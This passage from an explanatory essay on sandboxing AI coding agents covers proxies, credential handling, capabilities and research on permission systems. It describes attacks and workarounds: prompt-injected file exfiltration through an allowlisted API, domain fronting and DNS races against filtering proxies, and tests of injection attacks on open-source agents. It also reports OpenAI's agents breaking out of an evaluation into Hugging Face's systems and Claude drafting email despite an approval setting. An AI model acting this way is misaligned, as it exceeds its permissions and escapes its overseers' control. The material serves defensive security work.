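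In some setups, Codex stays in read-only mode until the user marks the folder as trusted. It also recommends read-only mode for folders without version control, where Alice would have no earlier version to restore if the agent made a mistake.

A trust prompt is weak protection, because people usually answer it before they have read the files. It also fails if an attacker changes a project that the user has reason to trust. ChainDrop planted its settings files in the maintainer's own repository, and the maintainer would presumably have answered yes to the prompt.

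Limiting what project settings can do is safer, even in a trusted folder. For example, Claude Code doesn't let a project turn off the sandbox's file restrictions. By default, a project can still name commands to run outside the sandbox, subject to the usual approval rules. Claude Code ignores these entries if a company's administrator has made the sandbox compulsory by turning off unsandboxed retries.

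#### Reviewing the changes

The shop's source code, tests and build scripts can't be on any list of protected files, because the agent has to change them. When Alice types "npm test" in an ordinary terminal, the agent's version of the tests runs with UID 1000. She has to either review the changes first or run the tests inside the sandbox too.

An overlay filesystem makes the review easier. The agent appears to edit the real files, but its changes go into a separate layer that Alice can inspect and then apply or discard. Anthropic recommends this approach in its guide to secure deployment. Sandlock can hold back a command's writes in a similar way.

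Version control is an easier substitute. OpenAI advises Codex users to start from a clean branch (a separate line of changes), commit often and review the differences. But Git's comparison leaves out files on the project's ignore list, which usually include the installed packages. If the agent altered one of those packages, the comparison wouldn't show it, and the shop would load the altered code the next time Alice started it. She can avoid this by deleting the installed packages and downloading them again before she runs anything outside the sandbox.

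Reviewing the agent's work once at the end of a task takes the user much less effort than approving every command. The timing is also better, because she can see everything the agent wrote before any of it runs with her rights.

### A request's route through a filtering proxy

The agent's commands need network access to install packages or read documentation. With unrestricted access, they could also send any file they can read to anyone. The usual compromise is a filtering proxy, a program outside the sandbox that makes connections for the commands, but only to approved sites.

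Suppose a sandboxed command in Claude Code runs npm on Linux to download a package:

1. The npm program runs in a network namespace with no outside connection. Environment variables tell it to use a proxy, and a small relay carries its traffic out to the proxy through a local socket.
2. It asks the proxy to connect to registry.npmjs.org.
3. The proxy compares that name with its lists of denied and allowed sites. If the name is on neither list, Claude Code normally asks Alice, who can allow the site for this session or permanently.
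4. The proxy looks up the site's address. It refuses if the name leads only to Alice's own machine or to certain other local addresses, such as the one that gives cloud servers information about themselves.
5. Otherwise the proxy connects and passes data in both directions. Npm and the registry encrypt the data, so the proxy can't read it.

Unlike in OpenAI's first Windows sandbox, a program that ignores these variables has no route to the network, so it fails. This also stops some harmless programs, including most database drivers, even when the site they need is on the list.

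In the mode that skips approvals, step 3 blocks only the denied sites, unless Alice or her administrator has turned on a strict list.

The proxy also relies on the name the program gives it in step 2. Large hosting companies serve many sites from the same machines, so a program can sometimes name an allowed site when it connects and a different one inside the encrypted request, a technique called domain fronting. A proxy that decrypts the traffic can detect this, but the programs in the sandbox must then be set up to accept the proxy's certificates in place of the real sites'. Claude Code has an experimental option to decrypt traffic, but uses it to handle credentials, not to filter content.

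Step 4 is open to another time-of-check to time-of-use race. A site's owner controls which address its name resolves to, and could give a public address when the proxy checks and a private one when it connects. OpenAI says the address check in Codex's proxy reduces this risk but does not eliminate it, because a complete defence would have to connect to the address it checked, as Sandlock does.

Someone also has to choose which sites the software can reach. OpenAI (2026) describes a policy for its own staff that lets Codex reach expected sites, requires approval for unfamiliar ones, and blocks a few such as pastebin.com, where anyone can publish text.

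### Data that left through an approved address

Claude Cowork's list of allowed sites included api.anthropic.com, the address of Anthropic's own service, because Cowork needs it to work. In January, Willison (2026) reported in *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* that the security company PromptArmor had found a way to steal files through that address. A malicious document in the user's workspace could get Claude to upload the user's other files to the attacker's Anthropic account.

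The virtual machine's isolation worked, and the proxy correctly allowed the request because the destination was on its list. The rule was inadequate because it checked the destination site but not whose account would receive the files.

Anthropic added a second proxy inside the virtual machine, which decrypts traffic to the company's service. It passes only requests that carry the token issued to that virtual machine, so it blocks requests that use an attacker's key. It also blocks certain request headers that could make Anthropic's servers fetch something on the program's behalf. Anthropic couldn't check requests on its servers, because a request from Cowork looks the same there as one from any other customer. But a program that became root in the virtual machine could probably interfere with the proxy, so a check outside the virtual machine would be stronger.

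Anthropic says that its model-level defences couldn't have helped, because there was nothing unusual for them to detect. This is convincing in the case of the employee who pasted in a phishing prompt, but less convincing here, where the instructions were hidden in a document. Prompt-injection defences are meant to detect such instructions, though none catches all of them.

Anthropic's broader conclusion is that adding a site to the list grants every function the site offers. The company had thought of the list as a filter on destinations and now prefers to call each entry a "capability grant". Hardy's capabilities were much narrower, since each one authorized the use of a particular file. An entry for a website can grant far more than the user had in mind:

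| Allowed site | Why Alice's agent needs it | What else a program can do there |
|---|---|---|
| api.anthropic.com | to get the model's answers | upload files to any Anthropic account whose key it has |
| github.com | to download the shop's code | publish text and files under any account whose token it has |
| registry.npmjs.org | to download packages | publish packages if it has a publishing token |

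The Nx attack and Shai-Hulud uploaded stolen secrets to public repositories on GitHub, so a rule that allows all of GitHub would not have stopped the uploads. Docker's *Policies* warns that allowing github.com gives access to everything on the site, including whatever its users post. The "Balanced" setting in Docker Sandboxes still allows code-hosting sites, because developers need them all the time.

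A narrower rule might let the agent download from a site but not upload to it, or might accept uploads to only one account. The proxy can't enforce such a rule on encrypted traffic. *The Agent Access Model*, Silverlock's paper for the network security company Cloudflare, makes the general point that a network filter can usually see where a connection goes, but can check the operation, the customer account or the recipient only if the protocol exposes them or a trusted proxy decrypts the traffic.

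An allowed service may also have wider network access than the sandbox, so a program can try to make the service send requests for it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in July 2026, OpenAI's agents did this with an internal package server during a supposedly isolated evaluation, then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

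### Credentials

When the agent has repaired the shop's tests, Alice wants it to propose the change on GitHub. GitHub can't see UIDs, so it identifies the requester by a token, a string of characters that stands for an account and a set of rights. It treats the request the same way whether the token came from Alice's terminal, her agent or a thief abroad. Once the token is inside the sandbox, namespaces and a second kernel don't limit what the token permits on GitHub.

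IMDA, a Singapore government agency, warns in a discussion of the AI agent OpenClaw that an attacker who takes over an agent gains access to every credential the agent uses for its user. Alice can supply a credential in several ways, which differ mainly in how much access the attacker would gain and for how long.

If Alice has already logged in with GitHub's command-line tool, giving the agent her own token takes almost no work. The agent can then do anything the token allows in every repository she can open, and GitHub records its actions as hers. Docker's instructions include a command that stores one GitHub login for all sandboxes. Lee advises against this in *Sandboxing coding agents* because it gives every sandbox access to the whole account.

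A **service account** is a separate account for a program, so the service's records show which actions the program took, and Alice can revoke its access without changing her own. Silverlock argues that service accounts suit agents badly because administrators designed them for long-lived software such as a payroll system. They often have broad rights and keys that nobody replaces for years. Even if an agent needs such a key for only ten minutes, copies can remain in logs and environment variables long afterwards. This criticism applies to how companies usually run service accounts, but an administrator could give one narrow rights and a short-lived key.

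Alice or her company can issue a token that covers only one task and expires when the task should be finished. OAuth, a widely used standard for giving programs access to online accounts, has an extension called token exchange (RFC 8693). A program can exchange one token for another that works for only one service or carries fewer rights. The new token can also identify both the person and the program acting for them.

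Another extension, DPoP (RFC 9449), ties a token to a secret key. Each request needs a fresh proof made with the key, so a stolen token is useless without the key. In Silverlock's design, the harness holds the key and the model never receives it. The proof covers the type of request and its address but not its contents, so a misled agent can still send something harmful through its own harness.

**A proxy that adds the credential.** The token can stay outside the sandbox altogether. In Claude Code, this works as follows:

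1. Alice marks her GitHub token as a secret to mask and names api.github.com as the only site that may receive it.
2. Sandboxed commands get a placeholder instead of the token.
3. A command sends GitHub a request that contains the placeholder.
4. The proxy outside the sandbox decrypts the request, replaces the placeholder with the real token and sends the request on.

A malicious package that copies all the environment variables gets only the placeholder, which GitHub won't accept. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* also recommends keeping secrets outside the sandbox and having a broker add them to approved requests. It warns that a secrets manager, a service that stores passwords and keys, doesn't protect a secret if a program fetches it and puts it in the sandbox's environment, because the agent's code can then read it.

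Masking takes care to set up. If Alice names no site in step 1, the proxy will send the real token to any site on her allowlist. She can mask only part of a file by giving a pattern that identifies the secret, but if the pattern matches nothing, Claude Code by default leaves the whole file readable. On macOS, Claude Code can't mask files and blocks them instead, so tools that need them stop working.

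Even when masking works, it only prevents theft of the token. While the session lasts, the agent can still use the token through the proxy, much as Alice's crossword game can log in with the keys in her SSH agent. The proxy therefore also needs to check what each request would do. The version of Claude Code that runs on Anthropic's servers has a dedicated Git proxy, and the sandbox identifies itself to that proxy with a limited credential. Anthropic says the proxy checks the requested operation, for example that a push (an upload of commits) goes to the permitted branch, before it attaches the real GitHub token.

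Some tasks need a secret only at the start, for example to download a company's private packages. OpenAI's cloud version of Codex gives secrets to the setup script and removes them before the agent begins. This is simpler than a proxy, but it protects the secrets only if the setup script doesn't leave a copy behind.

### An example with one repository

Suppose Alice's GitHub account has access to the web shop's repository and forty others that belong to her employer. The agent should upload its repair to a new branch called fix-tests and open a pull request, which is a proposal to merge the branch into main, the official version of the shop's code.

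Lee's instructions for GitHub show how to make a suitable token. Alice selects only the shop's repository and sets an early expiry date. She gives the agent read and write access to the repository's contents, issues and pull requests, and read-only access to the results of automated jobs, commit statuses and basic repository information. Lee has found these permissions sufficient for every agent so far.

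Lee's agents sign their commits with a separate SSH key, which can't access any repository because Lee registered it with GitHub only for signing. Docker Sandboxes can also connect a sandbox to the user's ordinary SSH agent, but if Alice did that, the narrow token would be pointless, because her usual key can access all forty-one repositories. Lee's script instead starts a second SSH agent that holds only the signing key.

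The table shows what GitHub or the proxy would allow with each kind of credential if a stranger's instructions in a README misled the agent. The service account in the example can write only to the shop's repository, and the proxy allows only the fix-tests branch of that repository.

| Attempt | Alice's own token | Service account's key | Token for one repository | Proxy that checks the branch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
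| Push the repair to fix-tests | allowed | allowed | allowed | allowed |
| Read her employer's code | allowed | refused | refused | refused |
| Push directly to main | allowed | allowed | allowed | refused |
| Use a stolen copy next month | works until someone revokes it | works until someone revokes it | fails if the token has expired | no copy to steal |
| Push a password from the shop folder to fix-tests | allowed | allowed | allowed | allowed |

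Alice can close one gap without a proxy by setting GitHub to refuse direct pushes to main. The last row is harder to fix because the agent has to be able to write to its branch, and a proxy that checks only the branch's name accepts any text there. If the repository is public, anybody can read the password as soon as the agent pushes it. The practical defence is to keep passwords out of the files the agent can read.

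Alice reviews the pull request before she merges it, but some of the agent's code may run before her review. Many projects have GitHub test every new branch automatically, so GitHub's build machines would run the agent's code as soon as it reached fix-tests. The code could use any secret the project gives to the test job. The attacker in the Nx case got the publishing token from an automated job, so Alice should make sure the test job has no such token.

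## Granting rights for a task instead of a user

Sandboxes and filtering proxies remove some of the access a program would otherwise inherit from its user. In an older approach, the program starts with no access, and someone gives it the specific files and connections its task needs.

### Capabilities

Hardy's remedy for the confused deputy was the capability, an unforgeable reference that identifies a resource and permits its holder to use it. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) traces the idea to Dennis and Van Horn, who published it in 1966. Later systems based on capabilities include the operating systems Hydra and Fuchsia and the programming language E.

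Unix separates naming a file from having the right to open it. Any program can supply a file's name, but the kernel checks the program's UID to decide whether it may open the file. Unix's closest equivalent to a capability, which combines the two, is the file descriptor, the number a process gets when it opens a file. The process can't alter the kernel's table of open files, so a made-up number refers either to nothing or to a file the process already has open. But unlike a pure capability system, Unix also lets a process open new files by name, with all its user's rights.

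A program can pass a capability to another program, and can weaken it first but never strengthen it. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) treats this rule as the central insight of capability theory. For example, Alice's editor, which may read and write her report, could give the spelling checker a capability that only allows reading it.

Hardy's compiler, which overwrote a billing file because a user gave it that file's name, would work like this with capabilities:

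1. The staff who install the compiler give it one capability, which lets it write to the statistics file, STAT.
2. A user who wants debugging output opens a file with their own rights and passes the compiler the resulting capability instead of a name.
3. The compiler writes the statistics through the first capability and the debugging output through the user's.
4. A user who wants to overwrite BILL has no capability for it and so has nothing to pass. The word "BILL" gives the compiler no way to open the file.

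The compiler never has to specify whose authority it is using, because each capability includes its own. If it needs a third source of authority, it gets a third capability. Tymshare's system call for switching authorities offered only two. But the confusion can return if programmers go back to using file names. For example, if the staff gave the compiler a capability for the whole SYSX directory, and it looked up the file name the user supplied there, BILL would be exposed again.

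Capabilities also limit what a Trojan horse can do. Alice's crossword game would receive only its word lists and a file for the score. It couldn't open her tax returns, because there would be no general "Alice's rights" for it to use.

Linux also uses the word "capabilities" for the privileges that divide up root's power, but these don't identify a resource. A process with the capability to override file permissions can use it on any file it can name, so it can still be a confused deputy.

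### Capsicum

In 2010, Robert Watson and colleagues showed how to add capabilities in the original sense to an existing Unix. Their system, Capsicum, is now part of FreeBSD. A process calls cap_enter to switch to capability mode, which it can never leave and which its children inherit. From then on, the kernel refuses requests that depend on a global name, such as an absolute path or a network address. The process can still use the descriptors it holds, and a descriptor for a directory lets it open files beneath that directory. Each descriptor carries a list of rights, so a launcher can give the process a file that it may read but not change.

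Watson's team adapted several real programs. The Chromium browser needed only about 100 changed lines, largely because its developers had already moved the risky work of displaying pages into separate processes. The network tool tcpdump was also easy to adapt, but it could no longer look up machine names because the library it used for this opened its own files and connections, which capability mode forbids.

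That failure shows why Capsicum didn't spread to whole desktops. A developer has to find everything a program and its libraries open, and have the program either open it in advance or get it from a helper. FreeBSD's developers have done this for several system tools. Alice can't just switch Capsicum on for an old program, because the program would probably fail the first time it looked for its configuration file.

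### File choosers and portals

Desktop programs already ask their users which file to open. A system can treat the answer as permission. Flatpak, which packages Linux desktop programs and runs them in bubblewrap sandboxes, does this with services called portals:

1. Alice clicks "Open" in a sandboxed editor. The editor asks a portal, which runs outside the sandbox, for a file.
2. The portal shows a file chooser that runs with Alice's rights. She can browse all her files in it, but the editor can't see the list.
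3. She picks report.odt.
4. The portal makes that file available inside the sandbox and tells the editor where to find it.

Alice's click both identifies the file and grants access to it, as a capability does. She would have clicked anyway, so she has no extra question to answer. Apple's sandbox for Mac programs uses the same method.

Granting access only to the files a user picks works well for an editor that opens one document at a time, but badly for a program that needs many files its user never thinks about, such as a video editor whose project refers to clips in ten folders. Flatpak therefore also lets developers request access to a whole folder in advance. Many request the entire home directory, which lets an editor read Alice's tax returns even if she never picks them.

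### Permissions at run time

Before 2015, Android listed an app's permissions during installation, and a user had to accept them all or do without the app. Since version 6, an app has had to request access to anything sensitive, such as the camera or the user's location, when it needs it. The user can refuse and keep the app, or agree and change the setting later. Newer versions also let the user grant permission for one occasion only, and they revoke permissions from apps that the user hasn't opened for months.

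This gives users a real choice, and the request usually comes when its purpose is clear. But most of these permissions cover a whole category rather than a single item. If Alice lets a game read her contacts so that she can invite Bob, the game gets every contact's details.

### Why desktops kept the old rule

Android's designers could impose permissions from the start because there were no existing Android apps to break, but desktops have decades of programs that rely on being able to open any path. A compiler, for example, reads hundreds of files to build one program, too many for a person to pick in a file chooser.

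Permission prompts are a poor substitute for granting rights by task, because people tire of them, as Claude Code's users did. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) cites research on other software that also found users grant too much access when prompts overwhelm them.

An AI agent removes part of the first obstacle because its harness is new software, which its makers can design around narrow grants. But the agent mostly runs existing tools. If it gets a capability for one source file, it still has to start a compiler that was written assuming access to the whole file system.

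### Can the task supply the limits?

An Android developer knows what an app does and can declare the permissions it needs. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) points out that an agent has no such developer, only a user who types a task in ordinary language and may know nothing about security.

The description of a task may be enough to determine which rights an agent needs. "Find out why the tests fail and fix it" implies access to the web shop's code but not to Alice's tax returns. Human employees get broad standing rights because nobody has time to adjust them for each job. An agent's jobs arrive as text, so software can read each one before granting any rights.

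Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, tested task-based permissions on 600 invented office tasks with 15 possible permissions, each weighted by risk. Noyan trained a small language model on 500 of the tasks and tested it on the other 100. Limiting each agent to its department's permissions removed 27.9 percent of the weighted exposure, compared with granting every permission. Also using the model to predict each task's needs from its description raised the reduction to 84.4 percent.

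Along with this saving, the model wrongly withheld some permissions, which the measure also counts. In the tests, 21 percent of tasks lacked at least one permission they needed. Claude Haiku 4.5, a larger general model, reduced this to 11 percent but granted more unneeded permissions. Before the experiment, Noyan had set a standard for real use that required fewer than 10 percent of tasks to lack a needed permission and at least 90 percent precision in the permissions granted. No configuration met both conditions. Haiku 4.5 dates from 2025, so newer models may do better.

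Choosing from a short list of policies is easier. *ceLLMate* (2025), a sandbox for agents that use a web browser, has a model select which ready-made policies a task requires. Leading models chose correctly more than 94 percent of the time. Someone still has to write the policies, which is more practical for a shopping site with a few functions than for a Linux machine.

A more fundamental objection to Noyan's design is that it makes access control depend on the model. The design relies on the task description, and if an attacker has altered it, the model will grant too much. The risk is smaller than with an agent that can expand its own rights as it reads, because the model predicts which rights the task needs before the agent opens any untrusted file. Even an unaltered description may be too vague. "Sort out the problem with the shop" could mean repairing the code, refunding a customer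 or changing the live database.

*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) surveys recent research and concludes that a system that perfectly predicts which permissions a plan needs can still grant too many, because the agent may have chosen the wrong plan. For example, an assistant preparing a report could process the approved records locally, or fetch a larger set and send it to an outside analysis service. Even if the second plan needs every permission it requests, the assistant could prepare the report with fewer permissions by following the first.

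They therefore want the agent to look for a plan that fits the rights it has before it asks for more. If G is the set of permissions already granted and A(p) is the set that plan p requires, the agent should look for a plan that would do the job well enough and for which A(p) ⊆ G, meaning that G contains every permission the plan requires. It should request an additional permission, accept a more modest result or ask what the user meant only if it finds no such plan.

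An agent often can't compare plans until it has looked around, so Zhou and Zhang suggest authorizing limited exploration first. Alice's agent might start with permission to read the shop folder but no network access. If it discovers that a test fails because a package is out of date, it can ask to download that package from npm, so Alice gets one specific question instead of thirty vague ones. Zhou and Zhang propose this as a direction for research and haven't tested it. Deciding what the agent may explore still takes judgement, since a folder that looks harmless may contain a password.

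They also distinguish information that helps an agent act within its rights from information that changes those rights. For example, Alice's agent may use a README to find out which package is missing, but the README has no authority to let the agent upload a file. Progent, which they survey, applies a simple version of this rule. According to *Agent libOS* (2026), Progent tightens its own rules automatically but needs approval to loosen them.

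*AgenticOS* (2026) proposes a new operating system that would avoid late requests by requiring each agent to describe its task before it starts. The system would then generate the smallest set of capabilities for that task. It would also forbid agents to start arbitrary programs, which suits an agent that files invoices but would stop a coding agent from running the tests it has just repaired.

### What happens when users set the limits

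A user could instead write the rules. Michael and Roesner examined 21 systems and proposals from 2024 to 2026 that let individual users control an agent's permissions, and found three recurring aims:

| Aim | Systems that pursue it |
|---|---|
| Little work for the user | 12 |
| Rules with a precise, formal meaning | 11 |
| Enforcement that gives the same answer every time | 12 |

None of the 21 systems fully combines little work for the user, predictable enforcement and formal rules. Of the systems that spare the user work, five also have predictable enforcement and another two have formal rules. None of the 21 has enforcement code that has been proved correct, and only six clearly let users change or withdraw a permission later. Michael and Roesner believe that a system with all three qualities is possible, because existing systems already combine various pairs of them.

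They also tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026. These mostly offered frequent prompts or review by a model, with little in between. In Anthropic's Claude chatbot, they set email to "Needs approval", but Claude still created a draft without asking, saying that their request had implied permission. Users of Claude Cowork couldn't withdraw access to a folder from an old session. Codex was clearer, with a visible setting for model review that was off by default. The makers may have changed these details since.

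Letting people write rules in advance may help less than one would expect. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an agent through the same simulated day. The agent took 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved each action, another relied on a model, and a third set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories, such as spending money or deleting something.

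The group that set rules did worst. It blocked 20.1 percentage points less of the overreach than people who were asked to approve every action, and 14.5 points less than the model. Its 35 members let through 148 of 245 overreaching actions, 133 of them by approving a prompt. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions themselves.

The groups differed in several ways, so the experiment doesn't show which feature caused the difference, and mistakes in the simulation cost nobody any money. Still, it suggests that a clear form may not be enough to get people to settle permissions in advance, and that they may want to see the specific case first. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, found that their decisions depended on the task, the risk and whether they could undo the action. It recommends that systems keep what an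 agent may do separate from what the user asked for.

### Agents designed like operating systems

In *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) propose that makers of agents borrow from operating systems. They compare the language model to an untrusted user, the harness to the kernel and the agent's tools to system calls. The harness should therefore enforce its rules regardless of what the model produces, just as a kernel enforces its rules regardless of what a user types.

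Pirch and colleagues tested how far four open-source agents are from this. The best known, OpenClaw, works across a user's files, email and other accounts. NemoClaw runs OpenClaw inside a container with extra controls, IronClaw is a new version that puts security first, and Nanobot is deliberately small. They tried 16 attacks, delivered through chat messages or malicious add-ons. Each agent ran in a virtual machine that they reset before every attack, and a monitor in the kernel recorded what actually happened. An attack counted as successful if it worked in any of three attempts.

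| Agent | Attacks that succeeded | Attacks that failed | Not applicable |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| NemoClaw | 11 | 5 | 0 |
| IronClaw | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Nanobot | 7 | 8 | 1 |

NemoClaw's container stopped attacks on the agent's program code, its configuration and credentials stored on the machine. It didn't stop one person who chatted with the agent from obtaining another person's secret, an attack that worked against all four agents. A container separates the agent from the computer, but both people's messages were inside the container.

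The choice of model mattered more than the main results suggest. Pirch and colleagues used Qwen 3.5, which mostly followed instructions. When they repeated the attacks on OpenClaw with GPT-5.5, only five of the 16 worked without changes. They made little effort to adapt the rest, so a determined attacker might do better. IronClaw's result hardly changed, with six attacks succeeding instead of seven.

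These attacks showed in tests that the four agents lacked barriers. As a remedy, Pirch and colleagues suggest that each add-on should declare its permissions, so that a weather add-on can't read email, and that the harness should check them at every use. They didn't build or test this, and they expect users to tire of approving permissions, as they do on phones.

### Recording who an agent acts for

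A separate account for Alice's agent leaves the kernel with no record that UID 1003 works for her. Several researchers argue that an operating system should treat delegation as a basic relationship, as it now treats the ownership of a file. Each request would then carry two identities, the agent's and Alice's, along with the limits of the task. The system would allow a request only if Alice could make it herself and the task includes it:

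| The agent's request | Alice's own rights | The task's limits | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change a test in the shop folder | allow | allow | allowed |
| Read her tax returns | allow | refuse | refused |
| Read an accounts file after she has left that department | refuse | allow | refused |

Today's kernel would give the wrong result for the last row if an access control list still named the agent's account. The log would also improve, because it would show that the agent changed the test on Alice's behalf.

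Parts of this approach are old. *Authentication in the Taos Operating System* describes a working research system that handled identity at a very low level, so that all its programs represented it consistently. The system could represent one party acting for another, even across a network.

Most of the recent versions are proposals. In *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)*, Sharma and Shah (2026) argue that a process records what is running but not its goal or who delegated the work. They would give agents capabilities with time limits and allowed ranges, enforced by a layer above the existing kernel. Their design is conceptual. The essay *From Computer-Use Agents to Agent-Use Computers* (2025) also describes a conceptual design, which would make the agent a sub-user of the machine and put a broker between it and other programs. If Alice wants an agent to draft emails but not send them, the broker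 would not offer it a way to send.

Zou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *AgentKernel*, give one of the most detailed designs. Their "kernel" is a security layer that works with the Linux kernel and controls every route from an agent to its model, tools and stored data. An agent's effective rights are the overlap of three sets:

S_eff = S_dev ∩ S_ops ∩ S_ctx

The developer sets the maximum permissions an agent can have (S_dev), the operator grants some of them (S_ops), and the system narrows those further for the situation (S_ctx). For example, the developer might permit an agent to read the shop folder, write to it and use npm. If the operator permits only reading and writing, and the situation calls only for reading, the agent may only read the folder.

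An agent would have to request a sub-agent from this layer, much as a Linux process calls the kernel to fork. The layer checks that the sub-agent's rights don't exceed its parent's, limits the length of the delegation chain, and makes the new rights expire no later than the parent's. If an operator revokes the parent's rights, all its descendants lose theirs too. On Unix, by contrast, a child process keeps its UID even after its parent exits.

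Zou and colleagues acknowledge that they have not yet thoroughly tested speed and security and have put off formal proofs. They also don't say who would write an agent's limits, which is the hardest part of the problem for Alice. One rule looks too strict as written. An agent that combines several add-ons gets only the permissions they all share, so combining an add-on that only reads files with one that only contacts GitHub would leave the agent with no permissions.

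*DelegateGuard* (2026) reduces delegation to four operations on a table of capabilities. The system creates a first capability from the user's task, derives narrower ones for sub-agents, checks each action against them, and can revoke any capability together with everything derived from it. It treats the model's output only as advice. But the first capability comes from a trusted policy for the task, so turning a vague request into exact limits is still difficult.

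Narrow capabilities alone don't enforce a shared limit. Zhou and Zhang give the example of an agent that may buy one item and asks two sub-agents to look for it. If each sub-agent has permission to buy one, both can stay within their own limits and the user ends up with two. The system therefore has to keep a common record and reserve the purchase for one sub-agent before that sub-agent pays. If the payment times out, the system has to check whether the shop received the order before allowing another attempt. Revoking the capability would block a new attempt, but it wouldn't cancel an order that the shop has already accepted.
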